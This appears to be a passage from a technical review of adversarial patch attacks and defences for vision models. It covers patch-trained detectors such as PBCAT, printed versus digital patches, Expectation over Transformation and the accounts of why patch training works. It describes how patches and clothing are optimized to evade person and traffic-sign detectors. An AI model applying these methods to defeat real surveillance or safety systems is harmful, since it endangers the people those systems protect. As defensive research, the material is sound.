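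Zhang, Hu and colleagues did not test PBCAT, whose scores of 60.2 and 56.4 might fall in the same way. Their unrestricted attack would test PBCAT's transfer to clothing better than either of the original textures. The published scores also come from attacks run with settings that researchers had chosen for undefended detectors. Longer optimization might lower the scores further, as it did for the pedestrian detector of Chiang, Chan and Wu.

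### Later work

Nobody seems to have published an independent replication of PBCAT. The closest check so far is *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with the PBCAT paper. It remeasured the noise-only baseline but not PBCAT itself, and the baseline's scores for Faster R-CNN were within about 1.5 points of the earlier ones.

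They also added AdvTshirt, an attack with a larger rectangular patch that deforms with a shirt, and their own masking defense. The defense separates a greyscale copy of the image into several scales of detail and blurs regions where the detail is unusually strong. It then runs the detector on several versions of the image and merges the results. The table gives AP50 for Faster R-CNN under adaptive attacks.

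| Defense | AdvPatch | AdvTshirt | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.0 | 8.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Noise training | 55.5 | 9.6 | 29.1 | 39.6 |
| Masking | 58.8 | 60.2 | 15.9 | 4.7 |
| Both | 88.0 | 62.0 | 70.1 | 54.6 |

Enlarging the patch on the shirt removed nearly all the benefit of noise training, but the same detector kept some resistance to textures that cover more of the body. The attacks also differ in their restrictions and test images, so these scores don't show how area alone affects resistance.

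Without training on any patches, the combined defense scored about 10 points higher than PBCAT had against AdvPatch and AdvTexture, and about 2 points lower against AdvCaT. Zhang, Chang and colleagues explain that strong patterns trigger the masking, and that noise training resists patterns too faint to trigger it. Their proof shows that small pixel changes produce little detail, but the argument also needs the reverse, that a pattern with little detail changes the pixels only slightly. This is false in general, because a large area of plain color contains almost no detail, however much it differs from the original. The scores are more convincing than the proof because the group also tested attacks that deliberately reduced detail.

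PBCAT's training could be combined with this kind of masking, since masking changes only the input. *Detectors Learn the Wrong Thing* (Huang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different form of adversarial training for person detectors, intended to stop them from treating adversarial texture as a sign of a person.

Adversarial training has worked less well on thermal images. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) tested nine defenses of a YOLOv9 detector against an attack designed with 3D models. Adversarial training was the best defense, but it lowered the attack's success rate by only 11.3 points, from 86.4% to 75.1%. Adding plain black patches to a tenth of the training images lowered it by 9.2 points.

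Clothing attacks have also changed since Li and colleagues chose their tests. *AdvTiles* (2026) builds camouflage from tiles that the attacker can optimize separately, which allows finer control of detail than earlier camouflage methods. *VFACamou* (2026) reports that, against a standard Faster R-CNN, its own garment scored 93.0 and AdvTexture scored 12.1, where a higher score means a more effective attack. The size of this gap depends partly on the test conditions, because AdvTexture almost completely defeated the same type of detector in Li and colleagues' experiments.

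## Printed and photographed patches

In the real world, adversarial clothing is printed on fabric and photographed before it reaches a detector. PBCAT's scores against clothing come from computer-rendered images, and nearly all other tests of patch-trained models are also digital. Several researchers have argued that this difference hardly matters. Printing weakens a patch, they say, so a model that resists the digital version should resist the printed one at least as well.

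### From file to photograph

A pattern changes at every stage between the attacker's file and the model's input:

1. Printing alters the colors. A printer can't reproduce every color a screen can show, and black ink still reflects some light, so the pattern loses contrast.
2. The material bends. *Diffusion to Confusion* (2023) describes patches put on T-shirts by heat transfer, as well as on canvas and paper. Paper curls, while cloth also folds and stretches, which distorts the pattern and hides parts of it.
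3. Lighting changes the colors again. Shade darkens the patch, colored light shifts its hues, and a glossy surface can reflect a lamp as a white spot.
4. Distance removes detail. If a pattern of 300x300 values fills only 30x30 pixels in the photograph, each pixel averages about 100 of those values.
5. The viewing angle changes the outline. A square turned 60 degrees away from the camera looks about half as wide, and its nearer edge looks taller than its farther one.
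6. The camera blurs and compresses the image. Motion and poor focus mix neighboring pixels, and JPEG compression discards fine detail.

Attackers may have little control over these stages. Brown and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that someone could share a patch over the Internet for others to print. It would then have to work with printers, cameras and scenes its designer had never seen.

### Optimizing for many views

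An image-specific patch that fails after a shift of one pixel is unlikely to survive all this. Attackers therefore use Expectation over Transformation, which Anish Athalye and colleagues published in 2018. It looks for one pattern that works on average over many simulated views:

min over p of E[ L( f( t(x, p) ), y' ) ]

Here p is the patch, x is a photograph of a scene, t is a random transformation that puts the patch into the scene, and y' is the class the attacker wants the model to output. E is the average over scenes and transformations. As with other universal patches, the attacker updates a single pattern, changing the scene and the patch's position, size and rotation at every step. The gradient passes back through each transformation to the flat digital pattern.

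The attacker can also simulate changes in brightness, blur or the bending of cloth. A pattern that has to work in all these conditions is usually less effective in any one view than a pattern made for that view alone.

Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) used this method in *APRICOT* to make 60 patches, each meant to make a detector report an object that isn't there. They simulated every rotation and sizes from 5% to 50% of the image, and updated each patch 500 times. They didn't simulate the slanted outline of a patch seen from the side.

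*Making an Invisibility Cloak* (2019) compares printed patches made with different transformations, including one that used only resizing and another that used warping to imitate bent surfaces. A flipped patch, used as a control, performed poorly, so the printed patches' effect came from their particular pattern and not just from bright colors or texture.

Some optimized patterns still work after being printed and photographed, even without special preparation. *Unadversarial Examples* (2020) describes patches designed to help a classifier recognize an object. The experimenters took patches from earlier digital tests, printed them on an ordinary inkjet printer, taped them to household objects and photographed them with a phone. With the patches, the classifier recognized a toy racing car in 83% of views, up from 22%, and a toy plane in 83%, up from 67%. Making a hostile patch work is harder,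 because it must usually override a correct answer instead of reinforcing it.

### Physically realizable attacks

Wu and colleagues tested DOA against what they called physically realizable attacks, meaning attacks that someone could carry out on a real object, that would not look very suspicious, and that would cause misclassification. But they did not print any of the attacks, and they deliberately ignored the limits that printing and changes of viewpoint impose. They therefore regarded their results as a lower bound on real-world robustness.

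Li and colleagues made a similar argument for PBCAT. They noted that physically realizable attacks typically succeed more often digitally than in the real world, where production errors and lighting weaken them. They argued that digital tests were therefore sufficient, and that a model that did well in them could be even more robust in reality. They also acknowledged that the patches from their attack on COCO photographs would be relatively hard to produce physically, because the attack had no penalty for abrupt color changes.

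Wu and colleagues argued by comparing what the two attackers can do, which could in principle give a guarantee. Li and colleagues argued from how well earlier attacks had worked after printing, which doesn't rule out a printed attack that works better.

### When the lower bound holds

By the inclusion rule, physical accuracy is at least as high as worst-case digital accuracy if the digital attacker could have made every image that photographing a real patch can produce.

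The condition is easy to meet inside the patch. If the digital attacker can choose any colors, it could already have chosen the ones that faded ink and dim light produce. Most of the difficulty is in the patch's outline and the area outside it.

Blur spreads the patch's colors into neighboring pixels. If it spreads them by one pixel on each side, an 8x8 patch affects 100 pixels instead of 64. A 70x70 patch would affect only about 6% more pixels, so this matters mainly for small images. JPEG compression has a similar effect because it processes pixels in blocks, so the patch can alter the rest of any block it touches.

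A bright patch can also make the camera darken the whole picture. This might cause errors, since DOA did not help its face models resist faint noise over the whole image. But that noise was optimized to cause errors, and an even change in brightness is probably much less harmful.

A rotated patch may not fit inside any of the training squares, even if its area stays the same. For example, an 8x8 square turned by 45 degrees is about 11.3 pixels across, too wide for an upright 8x8 training square. A square that only looks narrower because it faces partly away from the camera still fits.

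The patch's apparent size depends on distance:

width in pixels = focal length in pixels * real width / distance

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 40 cm patch is 40 pixels wide at 10 meters and 80 pixels wide at 5 meters, with four times the area. If a model was trained on patches of a fixed pixel size, an approaching patch may reach a size that was not in the training data. Scaling training patches to the person's bounding box, as PBCAT does, avoids most of this problem because the person and the patch grow at the same rate in the image.

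A patch looks larger to the camera when someone holds it in front of the body, especially at close range. If the person stands 2 meters from the camera and holds the patch half a meter forward, it looks a third wider than it would on the chest and covers about 78% more area. At 10 meters, holding it half a meter forward makes it look only 5% wider.

Even if every photograph lies inside the digital threat set, a published accuracy score may be too high because the digital attack missed the worst patches. A better-optimized printed patch could then push accuracy below that score.

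The guarantee also assumes that, without the patch, the scene would be as easy to recognize as the test images. A security camera may record darker, blurrier images than those in the test dataset, so a model can do worse in the real world than in the digital test even if the printed patch has almost no effect.

Video adds another complication because the patch looks slightly different in each frame. If a model fails on any one frame with probability q, and the failures are independent, the probability of at least one failure in n frames is

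1 - (1 - q)^n

If a model fails on 5% of frames and the failures are independent, it has about a 79% chance of failing at least once in 30 frames. Real frames are not independent, since neighboring ones look alike. Whether a single failure matters also depends on the attack. A false stop sign detected in one frame might make a car brake, but a person hiding from the detector has to fool it in nearly every frame.

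### How much printing weakens a patch

Braunegg and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of digital and printed patches. They printed their 60 patches, each 10 inches across, on matte card and gave each of 20 volunteers three at random. In the summer of 2019, the volunteers took 1,011 phone photographs in public places, indoors and outdoors, from various distances and angles. The card was visibly bent in about a quarter of the photographs.

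Braunegg and colleagues counted a patch as successful if the detector reported, with a confidence above 0.3, an object that overlapped it. They separately counted how often the reported object belonged to the class the patch was designed to imitate. They concluded that patches are less effective when photographed in the real world.

This comparison is complicated by patch size, because the patches covered between 5% and 25% of the digital test images but usually only about 2% of the photographs. As a rough correction, the middle column of figures in the table below takes the published digital success rates for small, medium and large patches and weights them by the number of photographs in each size group. All figures are percentages, and each detector was tested on patches made for it.

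| Detector | Reported object | Digital | Digital, weighted to match photograph sizes | Photographed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Intended class | 50 | 9 | 17 |
| Faster R-CNN | Any class | 89 | 80 | 43 |
| SSD | Intended class | 23 | 6 | 6 |
| SSD | Any class | 70 | 55 | 20 |
| RetinaNet | Intended class | 39 | 8 | 3 |
| RetinaNet | Any class | 78 | 62 | 29 |

Much of the apparent weakening of printed patches comes from their smaller size in the photographs. After correction for size, printed patches made Faster R-CNN report the intended class about twice as often as digital ones did. Among patches covering less than 10% of the image, the success rate was 15% in print and 7% in the digital test.

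This result is limited evidence because the digital rate for small patches comes from only 100 images, and photographs of the same patch are not independent. Still, it shows that a printed patch can be at least as effective as a digital one on at least one measure.

Printed patches were clearly weaker than digital ones at causing false detections of any class, even after the correction. Size may still explain part of the difference, because the small digital patches covered at least 5% of the image and most of the photographed ones covered less.

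Photographing a patch at a severe angle can evidently keep a detector from predicting the attacker's intended class without making its output correct. Faster R-CNN predicted that class in 21% of the photographs taken nearly head-on, 16% of those taken at a moderate angle, and none of the nine taken at a severe angle. In seven of those nine, however, it still detected some object on the patch.

Other experiments support the claim that printing weakens patches. *Making an Invisibility Cloak* reports that patches were less effective on printed posters than in digital images. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* found printed patches "entirely ineffective" against detectors trained on aerial and satellite images, and suggests that the real-world threat may be overstated. Those patches were placed in a desert, so the result is weak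 evidence about a sticker on a nearby traffic sign.

A printed patch can also work on a detector its maker did not target. *Making an Invisibility Cloak* reports that FCOS was the most vulnerable detector and that a patch made for YOLOv2 worked on it. These experiments show how printing affects patches, but they used ordinary detectors, so they don't show how patch training affects resistance to printed patches.

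### Recognizing printed patches after digital training

Braunegg and colleagues also tested whether training on digital patches carries over to printed ones, but for a different task, detecting the patches. They trained a detector on ordinary photographs with patches pasted in at random positions, sizes and angles, then tested it on the printed patches in their photographs.

The detector's average precision was 94.3% at a required overlap of 50% when it also learned to detect ordinary objects. A version trained on patches of random noise scored 93.6%. Training on pasted patches was therefore enough for the detector to find printed ones, despite the changes in color, lighting and angle.

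Braunegg and colleagues trained a detector to find patches, which is different from training a model to give the right answer despite them. They didn't optimize new patches against the detector as it learned, so this wasn't adversarial training either. They warned that an attacker with full access to the detector could probably evade it.

The photographs could also be used to test a patch-trained detector, but only against patches made for other models. Testing it against a patch optimized to fool it would require printing that patch and taking new photographs.

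### Noise-trained classifiers and printed patches

Pintor, Angioni and Sotgiu (2023) tested printed patches on adversarially trained classifiers. They used the ten universal patches from their ImageNet-Patch benchmark, which they had optimized against three ordinary networks together (AlexNet, ResNet18 and SqueezeNet). They photographed a joystick, a sandal and a lemon with each printed patch in three placements, for a total of 90 photographs.

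The test included three adversarially trained ResNet-50 models. Groups led by Logan Engstrom, Hadi Salman and Eric Wong had trained them against faint whole-image noise, not patches. The table gives accuracy in percent for these models and three ordinary ones.

| Model | Digital, no patch | Digital patch | Printed test, no patch | Printed patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet, used to make the patches | 58.0 | 9.4 | 45.6 | 22.2 |
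| ResNet18, used to make the patches | 69.7 | 28.9 | 57.8 | 28.9 |
| Inception v3 | 69.6 | 41.2 | 72.2 | 13.3 |
| ResNet-50, Engstrom | 62.5 | 49.5 | 33.3 | 22.2 |
| ResNet-50, Salman | 64.1 | 48.6 | 43.3 | 21.1 |
| ResNet-50, Wong | 53.5 | 38.5 | 31.1 | 7.8 |

Pintor and colleagues concluded that the printed patches were less effective than the digital ones but gave results in line with them. This is true for the networks used to make the patches, if success means that the model reports the patch's target class. The success rate fell from 61.0% with digital patches to 34.4% with printed ones for SqueezeNet, and from 43.1% to 23.3% for ResNet18.

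Accuracy, however, was lower with a printed patch than with a digital one for all three noise-trained models. For two of them, a digital patch lowered accuracy by about 15 points and a printed one by 22 or 23. For the third, Inception v3, the drop was 28 points with a digital patch and 59 with a printed one. The models' accuracy with digital patches was therefore not a lower bound on their accuracy in the physical test.

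The different test images can explain much of this. The digital test used a wide range of ImageNet photographs, while the printed test used three objects that the noise-trained models often misidentified even without a patch. A model trained on much more data, without adversarial training, correctly identified the object in all 90 patched photographs.

The noise-trained models predicted the patch's target class in only two to four of the 90 photographs, so most of their errors were not the ones the attack was designed to cause. A plain printed sticker in the same place might have caused many of them. Pintor and colleagues used random patches as a control in their digital tests but did not report a control for the printed test.

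### Printed attacks on adversarially trained models

The direct evidence for PBCAT is four videos of people wearing AdvTexture and AdvCaT clothing, indoors and outdoors. Li and colleagues obtained the videos from the researchers who had made the clothing. An ordinary Faster R-CNN often failed to detect the wearers, while the PBCAT version detected them in most frames.

This result is encouraging because the garments were real and moved with the people wearing them. But Li and colleagues did not report detection rates or how the result varied with distance or pose. Four videos also contain much less independent evidence than their number of frames suggests.

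More importantly, the garments came from attacks older than PBCAT, so nobody had optimized them against it. The videos therefore test whether clothing made for another detector also fools PBCAT, though Li and colleagues did not say which detector that was.

Patches made for an undefended detector are a much easier test than patches optimized against the defended one. In digital tests with two patches made for an ordinary Faster R-CNN, that detector had an AP50 of 31.7% and 54.4%, while the PBCAT version scored 90.9% and 86.3%. The PBCAT version scored 77.6% when AdvPatch was optimized directly against it. These are different attacks, so the gap is only suggestive. The clothing tests by Zhang, Hu and colleagues are clearer evidence, because the noise-trained Faster R-CNN resisted a garment made for the undefended detector but not an adaptive one, which is optimized against the defended detector.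 The PBCAT videos contain no adaptive garment.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues also made real clothing in 2025, and a single set defeated several defended versions of Faster R-CNN in physical tests. They did not test it against PBCAT. Their result still weakens the argument that printing makes attacks harmless and that digital tests are therefore enough. A physical attack can remain strong if it is well optimized and covers enough of the body.

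In 2023, Zhiyuan Cheng and colleagues adversarially trained networks that estimate distance from a single camera image, using attacks that could change only a limited number of pixels. They then tested the networks against physical patches in real driving scenes. Errors in estimated distance are hard to compare with the robust accuracy of classifiers or the AP50 of detectors.

Nobody seems to have optimized a patch against a patch-trained classifier or detector, printed it and tested photographs of it on that same model. Traffic lights would be a good place to try this. Pavlitska, Robb and colleagues printed the patches they had designed in 2025 to make red lights look green, and tested them on real traffic lights in a laboratory and an outdoor test area. They attacked ordinary detectors, although Metzen and colleagues had trained a patch-resistant traffic light detector four years earlier.

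## Tolerance of hidden regions or recognition of patch texture

A patch-trained model's resistance to a printed patch made specifically for it depends partly on what the model learned in training. It may have learned to do without the part of the image a patch covers, in which case a new pattern should do no more harm than one used in training. Or it may have learned something much narrower, such as what training patches look like.

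### Three accounts and their predictions

Occlusion invariance means giving the same correct answer whatever fills a hidden region, provided enough of the object stays visible. In the notation of the patch formula, a model f with this property satisfies

f((1 - m) * x + m * d) = f((1 - m) * x + m * d')

for any two patch contents d and d'.

A model with a texture shortcut recognizes the look of training patches, such as strong colors and fine grain, and discounts any region that shares it. On the optimizer account, training removes only the failures that the training attack can find, and a different or longer search will find others.

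A useful measure is the pattern gap between two patches with the same mask:

pattern gap = (score with a harmless patch) - (score with an optimized patch)

Occlusion invariance implies a gap of zero. The table gives the predictions of each account in more detail.

| Test patch | Occlusion invariance | Texture shortcut | Optimizer account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain grey | only missing evidence causes errors | no help from the shortcut | no help from training |
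| Piece of a photograph | same accuracy as grey | errors if the model takes it for an object | no help from training |
| Made by another generator | same accuracy as grey | errors if it looks unlike training patches | errors even if it looks like them |
| Larger | accuracy falls only as evidence disappears | accuracy holds while the look is familiar | errors if the added pixels allow new attacks |
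| Optimized for longer | no change | errors once the patch loses the familiar look | errors once the search goes beyond the training search |

The texture-shortcut and optimizer explanations are hard to tell apart because a new optimizer usually also produces patches that look different.

### Training on random colors

Rao and colleagues trained one model on unoptimized patches of random colors. Under the four-direction position search, its error was 99.9% on CIFAR10 and 79.9% on traffic signs, compared with 100% and 98.8% for the undefended model and 45.1% and 10.6% for the model trained against that attack. Their heat maps show that a patch could succeed against the random-color model from nearly any permitted position.

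A simple calculation suggests why training on random colors does so little to prepare a model for adversarial patches. An 8x8 color patch has 192 values between 0 and 1. Suppose a unit adds them up with weights that all have the same size a but differ in sign. Random values typically move the unit's output by about 4a from its level for mid-grey, because most of the changes cancel. An attacker who sets each value to 0 or 1 according to the sign of its weight moves the output by 96a, or 24 times as far. A model trained on random patches almost never encounters a change that large.

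The training helped against very short attacks. With ten attack steps at random positions, the random-color model had 54.7% error on CIFAR10, compared with 96.9% for the undefended model. With a thousand steps, its error was 97.5%. Training on non-adversarial occlusion is therefore not enough to make a model invariant to occlusion, but training on optimized patches might still be.

### Noise over the whole image

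DOA gave face models no useful protection against faint whole-image noise, although Wu and colleagues made this noise with PGD, the optimizer that also makes DOA's training patches. Under noise of up to 8 levels, all four DOA models had 0% accuracy, as did the undefended model. Under noise of up to 2 levels, they scored between 33% and 41%, below the undefended model's 44%.

None of the three accounts predicts resistance to this noise, which hides nothing and has no visible patch texture. The result is evidence against one version of the optimizer account, in which patch training only makes the gradients that PGD uses misleading. If DOA had made them misleading everywhere, the noise attack would have failed too. The gradients could still be misleading near patched images, which this test does not cover.

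On traffic signs, DOA's benefit is less limited to strong local changes. Under noise of up to 8 levels, the DOA sign models were 39% to 47% accurate, compared with 25% for the undefended model and 87% for the best noise-trained one.

### Patches cut from textures

To test for a texture shortcut, an attacker needs patches that do not look like PGD's. Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues (2020), in *PatchAttack*, built them from the textures of real objects. They prepared 30 texture images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes:

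1. Take training photographs of the class and mask out the regions that matter little to a classifier.
2. Run the photographs through VGG19 and compute Gram matrices, which record how strongly pairs of features occur together but not where they occur.
3. Sort the results into 30 clusters.
4. Starting from random noise, optimize an image until its Gram matrices match the center of a cluster.

The attack then trains a small network by reinforcement learning. The network chooses a texture image, a square to cut from it and a place to paste that square, and adjusts these choices according to a reward. The reward depends on the class probabilities that the attacked model returns, so the attacker needs no gradients from that model. If one patch fails, a new network learns where to add another.

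Textured patches covering about 3% of the image fooled ordinary ImageNet classifiers more than 99% of the time. Plain patches could also cause errors, but they did badly at producing a particular wrong label. Yang and colleagues explained that plain patches only remove information, while textures add misleading information.

They also attacked networks that other researchers had trained to rely more on an object's shape than on its texture. These networks were no more robust, even though the patches left most of each object's shape visible. Reducing a network's general reliance on texture therefore doesn't stop it from responding to a patch's texture.

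### A network built for natural occlusion

Cosgrove, Kortylewski and colleagues (2020) used these textures in *Robustness Out of the Box* to compare a patch-trained network with a compositional network, or CompNet, which is designed to recognize partly hidden objects. They fine-tuned three networks on PASCAL3D+, a collection of photographs of vehicles, furniture and other rigid objects: an ordinary VGG16, a VGG16 trained on patches using Rao and colleagues' published code, and a CompNet.

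A CompNet takes its features from VGG16 but replaces the final layers with a model of where each object's parts usually appear. In simplified form, the score of class y is

score(y) = sum over i of max( log p(f_i | y), log p(f_i | occluder) )

Here f_i is the feature vector at position i. The first probability measures how well f_i fits what class y normally has there, and the second measures how well it fits a general model of occluders, learned from images without the objects of interest. Where the occluder model fits better than every class, the position adds the same amount to all class scores, so it does not affect the prediction.

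A patch can still support a wrong class if its features resemble that class's parts. But both probabilities mix the same feature patterns in different proportions, so their ratio can't exceed the largest ratio between corresponding proportions. This limits how much each position can contribute to the wrong answer. It doesn't guarantee robustness, because a patch affects many positions and the limits may be loose.

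Cosgrove and colleagues attacked all three networks with textured patches and with Sparse-RS, a 2020 attack by Francesco Croce and colleagues. Sparse-RS tries random changes to a patch's pixels and position for each image. The patches together covered at most 10% of the image, regardless of how many there were. The table gives the percentage of correctly classified images that each attack caused a network to misclassify.

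| Network | Accuracy, no patch | 1 textured patch | 4 textured patches | 8 textured patches | 1 Sparse-RS patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, ordinary | 98.8 | 91.6 | 95.4 | 94.1 | 99.6 |
| VGG16, patch-trained | 96.0 | 34.2 | 79.5 | 95.7 | 75.4 |
| CompNet | 98.2 | 7.8 | 24.9 | 49.2 | 18.0 |

Patch training lowered the success rate of attacks with a single textured patch from 91.6% to 34.2%. The training patches started from random colors and changed pixel by pixel, so they probably looked nothing like these textures. A model that had only learned to recognize its training patches should have gained much less resistance to the textured ones.

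The patch-trained network lost all of its advantage over the ordinary one when the attacker split the same area into eight patches. This doesn't isolate the effect of the number of patches, because PatchAttack runs a new search for every patch it adds. The CompNet also did much worse against eight patches than against one, so part of the change is unrelated to patch training.

Both attacks are black-box, meaning they use a model's outputs but not its weights or gradients. This is a serious limitation for the CompNet result. A CompNet can be trained end to end, so an attacker could use its gradients to search for patterns that it wrongly detects as real parts. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that CompNets are more robust than patch-trained networks in the worst case.

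The objection doesn't show that the patch-trained network is robust, because an attacker with its weights could still run Sparse-RS. The worst-case success rate is therefore at least 75.4%. Cosgrove and colleagues didn't attack this network with PGD. Doing so would have shown whether the gradient-free search found failures that a gradient-based attack misses, as the optimizer account predicts.

The CompNet's advantage was also smaller on German traffic signs, where the patches covered at most 1% of the image. Without patches, the CompNet's accuracy was just 61.7%, because signs such as speed limits differ only in small details. Extra training and a second, ordinary network raised this to 93.0%, but Sparse-RS fooled the combination on 75.8% of signs, nearly as many as the 79.4% on which it fooled the patch-trained network.

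The patch-trained network's 79.4% is surprisingly bad compared with the sign models of Rao and colleagues, whose error stayed below 17% when training patches could move. Patch position may explain much of the difference, because Rao and colleagues never let a patch touch the center of a sign, while Cosgrove and colleagues' attacks could search for the most harmful place. Cosgrove and colleagues also used a different network and enlarged the signs to 224x224 pixels, so 1% of the image was about 500 pixels.

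Maps of the CompNet's occluder scores show that it located patches in several images and ignored them, including patches with wheel textures meant to suggest a vehicle. In some failures on signs, it still located the patch but misclassified the sign as a similar one because the patch covered the detail that distinguished them, an error that occlusion invariance can't prevent.

### Training against a patch generator

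Instead of using PGD, Gittings, Schneider and Collomosse (2020), in *Vax-a-Net*, made training patches with a generator, a second network that turns random numbers and a target class into a patch in one pass. They first trained the generator to fool the fixed classifier, then alternated between training the generator and training the classifier to resist its patches.

The classifier's loss had three parts:

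L(patched image, true class) + L(clean image, true class) + 2 * L(image of target class, target class)

Without the third part, the classifier could resist patches by never predicting the target class. The training patches were round, covered 1% to 25% of the image, and could be placed anywhere and rotated by up to 45 degrees.

The main tests used two attacks that were not part of training. One optimizes the pixels directly, following Brown and colleagues. The other, from earlier work by Gittings and colleagues, produces the patch with a deep image prior, a convolutional network whose structure favors patterns like those in natural images. The tests included two versions of each kind of patch, one made to attack the ordinary classifier and one made to attack the adversarially trained one.

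The table shows accuracy in percent for directly optimized patches on 50,000 ImageNet photographs.

| Network | Patch area | Ordinary network | Trained network, patch made for the ordinary one | Trained network, patch made for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 10% | 4.1 | 64.2 | 41.0 |
| VGG-19 | 25% | 0.6 | 49.5 | 14.7 |
| Inception v3 | 10% | 6.8 | 68.4 | 51.3 |
| Inception v3 | 25% | 1.4 | 54.1 | 23.5 |
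| Inception-ResNet v2 | 10% | 9.3 | 75.0 | 60.7 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 25% | 2.3 | 64.2 | 35.0 |

The last two columns come close to isolating the effect of patch content, because the model, patch size and random placement are the same and only the pattern differs. Patches made for the trained network lowered its accuracy by 14 to 23 points more than the other patches when covering 10% of the image, and by 29 to 35 points more when covering 25%. Hiding part of the image can't explain these differences, so the trained networks are not occlusion invariant.

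The adversarially trained networks learned something more general than the look of the generator's patches. When the attacker optimized against the trained network, the two attacks left accuracies within 7 points of each other for every network and patch size, although only one of them favors natural-looking patterns. The trained networks were also far more accurate than the ordinary ones under both attacks. Gittings and colleagues concluded that training had produced "real robustness to these patches", and had not merely taught the networks to hide gradients or ignore a particular group of patches.

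Counting an attack as successful only when the network outputs the patch's target class makes the network look more robust than it is. With a 10% patch made for the adversarially trained VGG-19, the network assigned the target class to only 5.3% of images. But it classified only 41.0% correctly, so more than half received some other wrong label. The ordinary network mislabels about 31% of images without any patch, so the new patches evidently still disrupted the trained network, even when they failed to produce the target class.

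Gittings and colleagues also tested one printed patch, designed to make VGG classify images as pot pie. Of 126 phone photographs of objects from 47 classes, the ordinary network classified 84 as pot pie and nine correctly. The adversarially trained network classified five as pot pie and 71 correctly. They apparently made the patch for the ordinary network, so this was an easier test for the adversarially trained one.

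Grad-CAM draws a heat map of the image regions that most support a chosen class. For a photograph of a shark with a patch designed to suggest a wallaby, it showed that the ordinary VGG-19 relied on the patch, while the adversarially trained one ignored the patch and relied on the shark. This is a single example, and it doesn't show whether the trained network can tolerate the loss of any region or only recognizes and ignores patch texture, because both would produce the same heat map.

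### The same method on detectors

*Defending Object Detection Networks Against Adversarial Patch Attacks* (Gittings, Schneider and Collomosse, 2021) applied the method to detectors and included a random-noise patch as a control, which the classifier tests had lacked. The attacks were designed to make the detector report an object where there was only a patch. All the patches covered 5% to 25% of the image.

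The table gives mAP on COCO for five trained detectors, averaged over the ten classes that the attacks imitated. "Old" patches were made for the undefended detector, and "new" patches were made for the trained detector. "Direct" attacks optimized the pixels directly, and "prior" attacks used a deep image prior.

| Trained detector | Noise | Old, direct | Old, prior | New, direct | New, prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
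| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 36.4 | 33.1 | 9.7 | 5.6 | 5.1 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNeXt-101 | 38.9 | 36.6 | 23.3 | 7.3 | 19.6 |
| RetinaNet, ResNet-50 | 33.9 | 30.9 | 15.0 | 4.4 | 4.9 |
| Mask R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 37.1 | 28.3 | 14.3 | 7.9 | 9.2 |
| Mask R-CNN, ResNeXt-101 | 40.4 | 40.6 | 20.4 | 14.9 | 17.6 |

For the first detector, the pattern gap for directly optimized patches was 31.2 points before training and 30.8 points after. The old patches now had almost no effect on the detector, but new ones did nearly as much harm as before. The two detectors with the larger ResNeXt-101 backbone improved more, though their gaps for directly optimized patches were still 26 and 32 points. The robot encoder that Xu and colleagues trained in 2025 also tolerated random noise far better than optimized patches.

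The difference between the two kinds of old patch seems to come from the trained detector relying on a texture shortcut. Neither kind was made to attack that detector, yet the patches made with the deep image prior did far more damage. Gittings and colleagues suggested that their generator could not produce patches similar enough to these. Alternatively, such patches may transfer better between networks regardless of training. Testing the old patches on a separately trained ordinary detector would have shown how well each kind transfers.

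Their explanation for the new patches was closer to the optimizer account. They thought the generator had probably not produced enough different attacks during training, perhaps because training was too short or poorly tuned.

### Patches that reveal the object

A detector can also use a training patch as a clue to where an object is, a problem Li and colleagues raised when they designed PBCAT. Attackers usually place the patch at a fixed point relative to the object's box, so a detector trained on such images could predict the box from the patch alone.

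PBCAT's random placement removes only part of the clue, because the patch's side is always about 28% of the box's diagonal. A detector that recognizes a patch 50 pixels wide could infer that the box's diagonal is about 177 pixels and its center is nearby, but not whether the box is tall or wide. Half of the objects in training have no patch, so the detector can't depend on the clue alone.

The concern is realistic, since the pedestrian detector of Chiang, Chan and Wu seems to have used patches to find people. A simple check would be to paste PBCAT's training patches onto an empty background and count the objects the PBCAT-trained detector finds there. Li and colleagues did not report such a test.

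Hingun and colleagues considered a related possibility, that their traffic sign detectors had memorized the training patterns without becoming robust. They tried patches made for other models, patches fitted to individual signs, and patches optimized under random color changes and added noise. Most of these attacks still failed, so the researchers tentatively concluded that the robustness was real. However, all the patches were the same size, and they were not designed to look different from the training patches.

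### Which account fits best

The evidence doesn't fit strict occlusion invariance, which would let a model tolerate a hidden region whatever pattern covered it. The generator-trained classifiers and detectors both did much worse when only the patch's pattern changed, and one network lost all its resistance when a patch was split into eight pieces.

Some models are nearly invariant to a patch's pattern under limited conditions. The Tiny ImageNet classifier that Metzen and colleagues trained with Meta Adversarial Training lost only 6 points of accuracy under the worst of four attacks. That figure includes any loss from the patch covering useful parts of the image, so the loss due to its pattern is probably smaller. But the patches were universal and mostly the same size as those used in training, and patches optimized for each image could do more damage.

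Recognizing patch texture can't be the whole explanation either, because patch training also helped against textures cut from real objects and against two very different attacks on the trained classifiers. It may still explain some of the resistance of models trained on a narrow range of patterns. One such model tested by Metzen and colleagues resisted attacks that started from random colors but not attacks that started from a piece of a photograph.

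A weaker form of the optimizer account fits the evidence best. Patch training makes a model tolerate the positions and patterns that the training search explored well, and some of this tolerance carries over to patches made by other optimizers. The tolerance is unreliable for positions and patterns that the search explored little. This would explain why Meta Adversarial Training, which keeps a varied pool of patches, did so much better than training on a single evolving patch.

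Recent work follows the same reasoning without testing it directly. *IPG* (2025) notes that optimizing a patch on a whole dataset tends to produce similar patches every time, which leaves blind spots in the trained detector. It optimizes patches on small random subsets of the images instead. This produced 25 patches in about 113 hours, while the usual method took 49 hours to make one. The new patches had a slightly lower success rate on average, 60% compared with 67%. They all share the same attack objective, so testing the trained detector on more of them can't distinguish between the three accounts.

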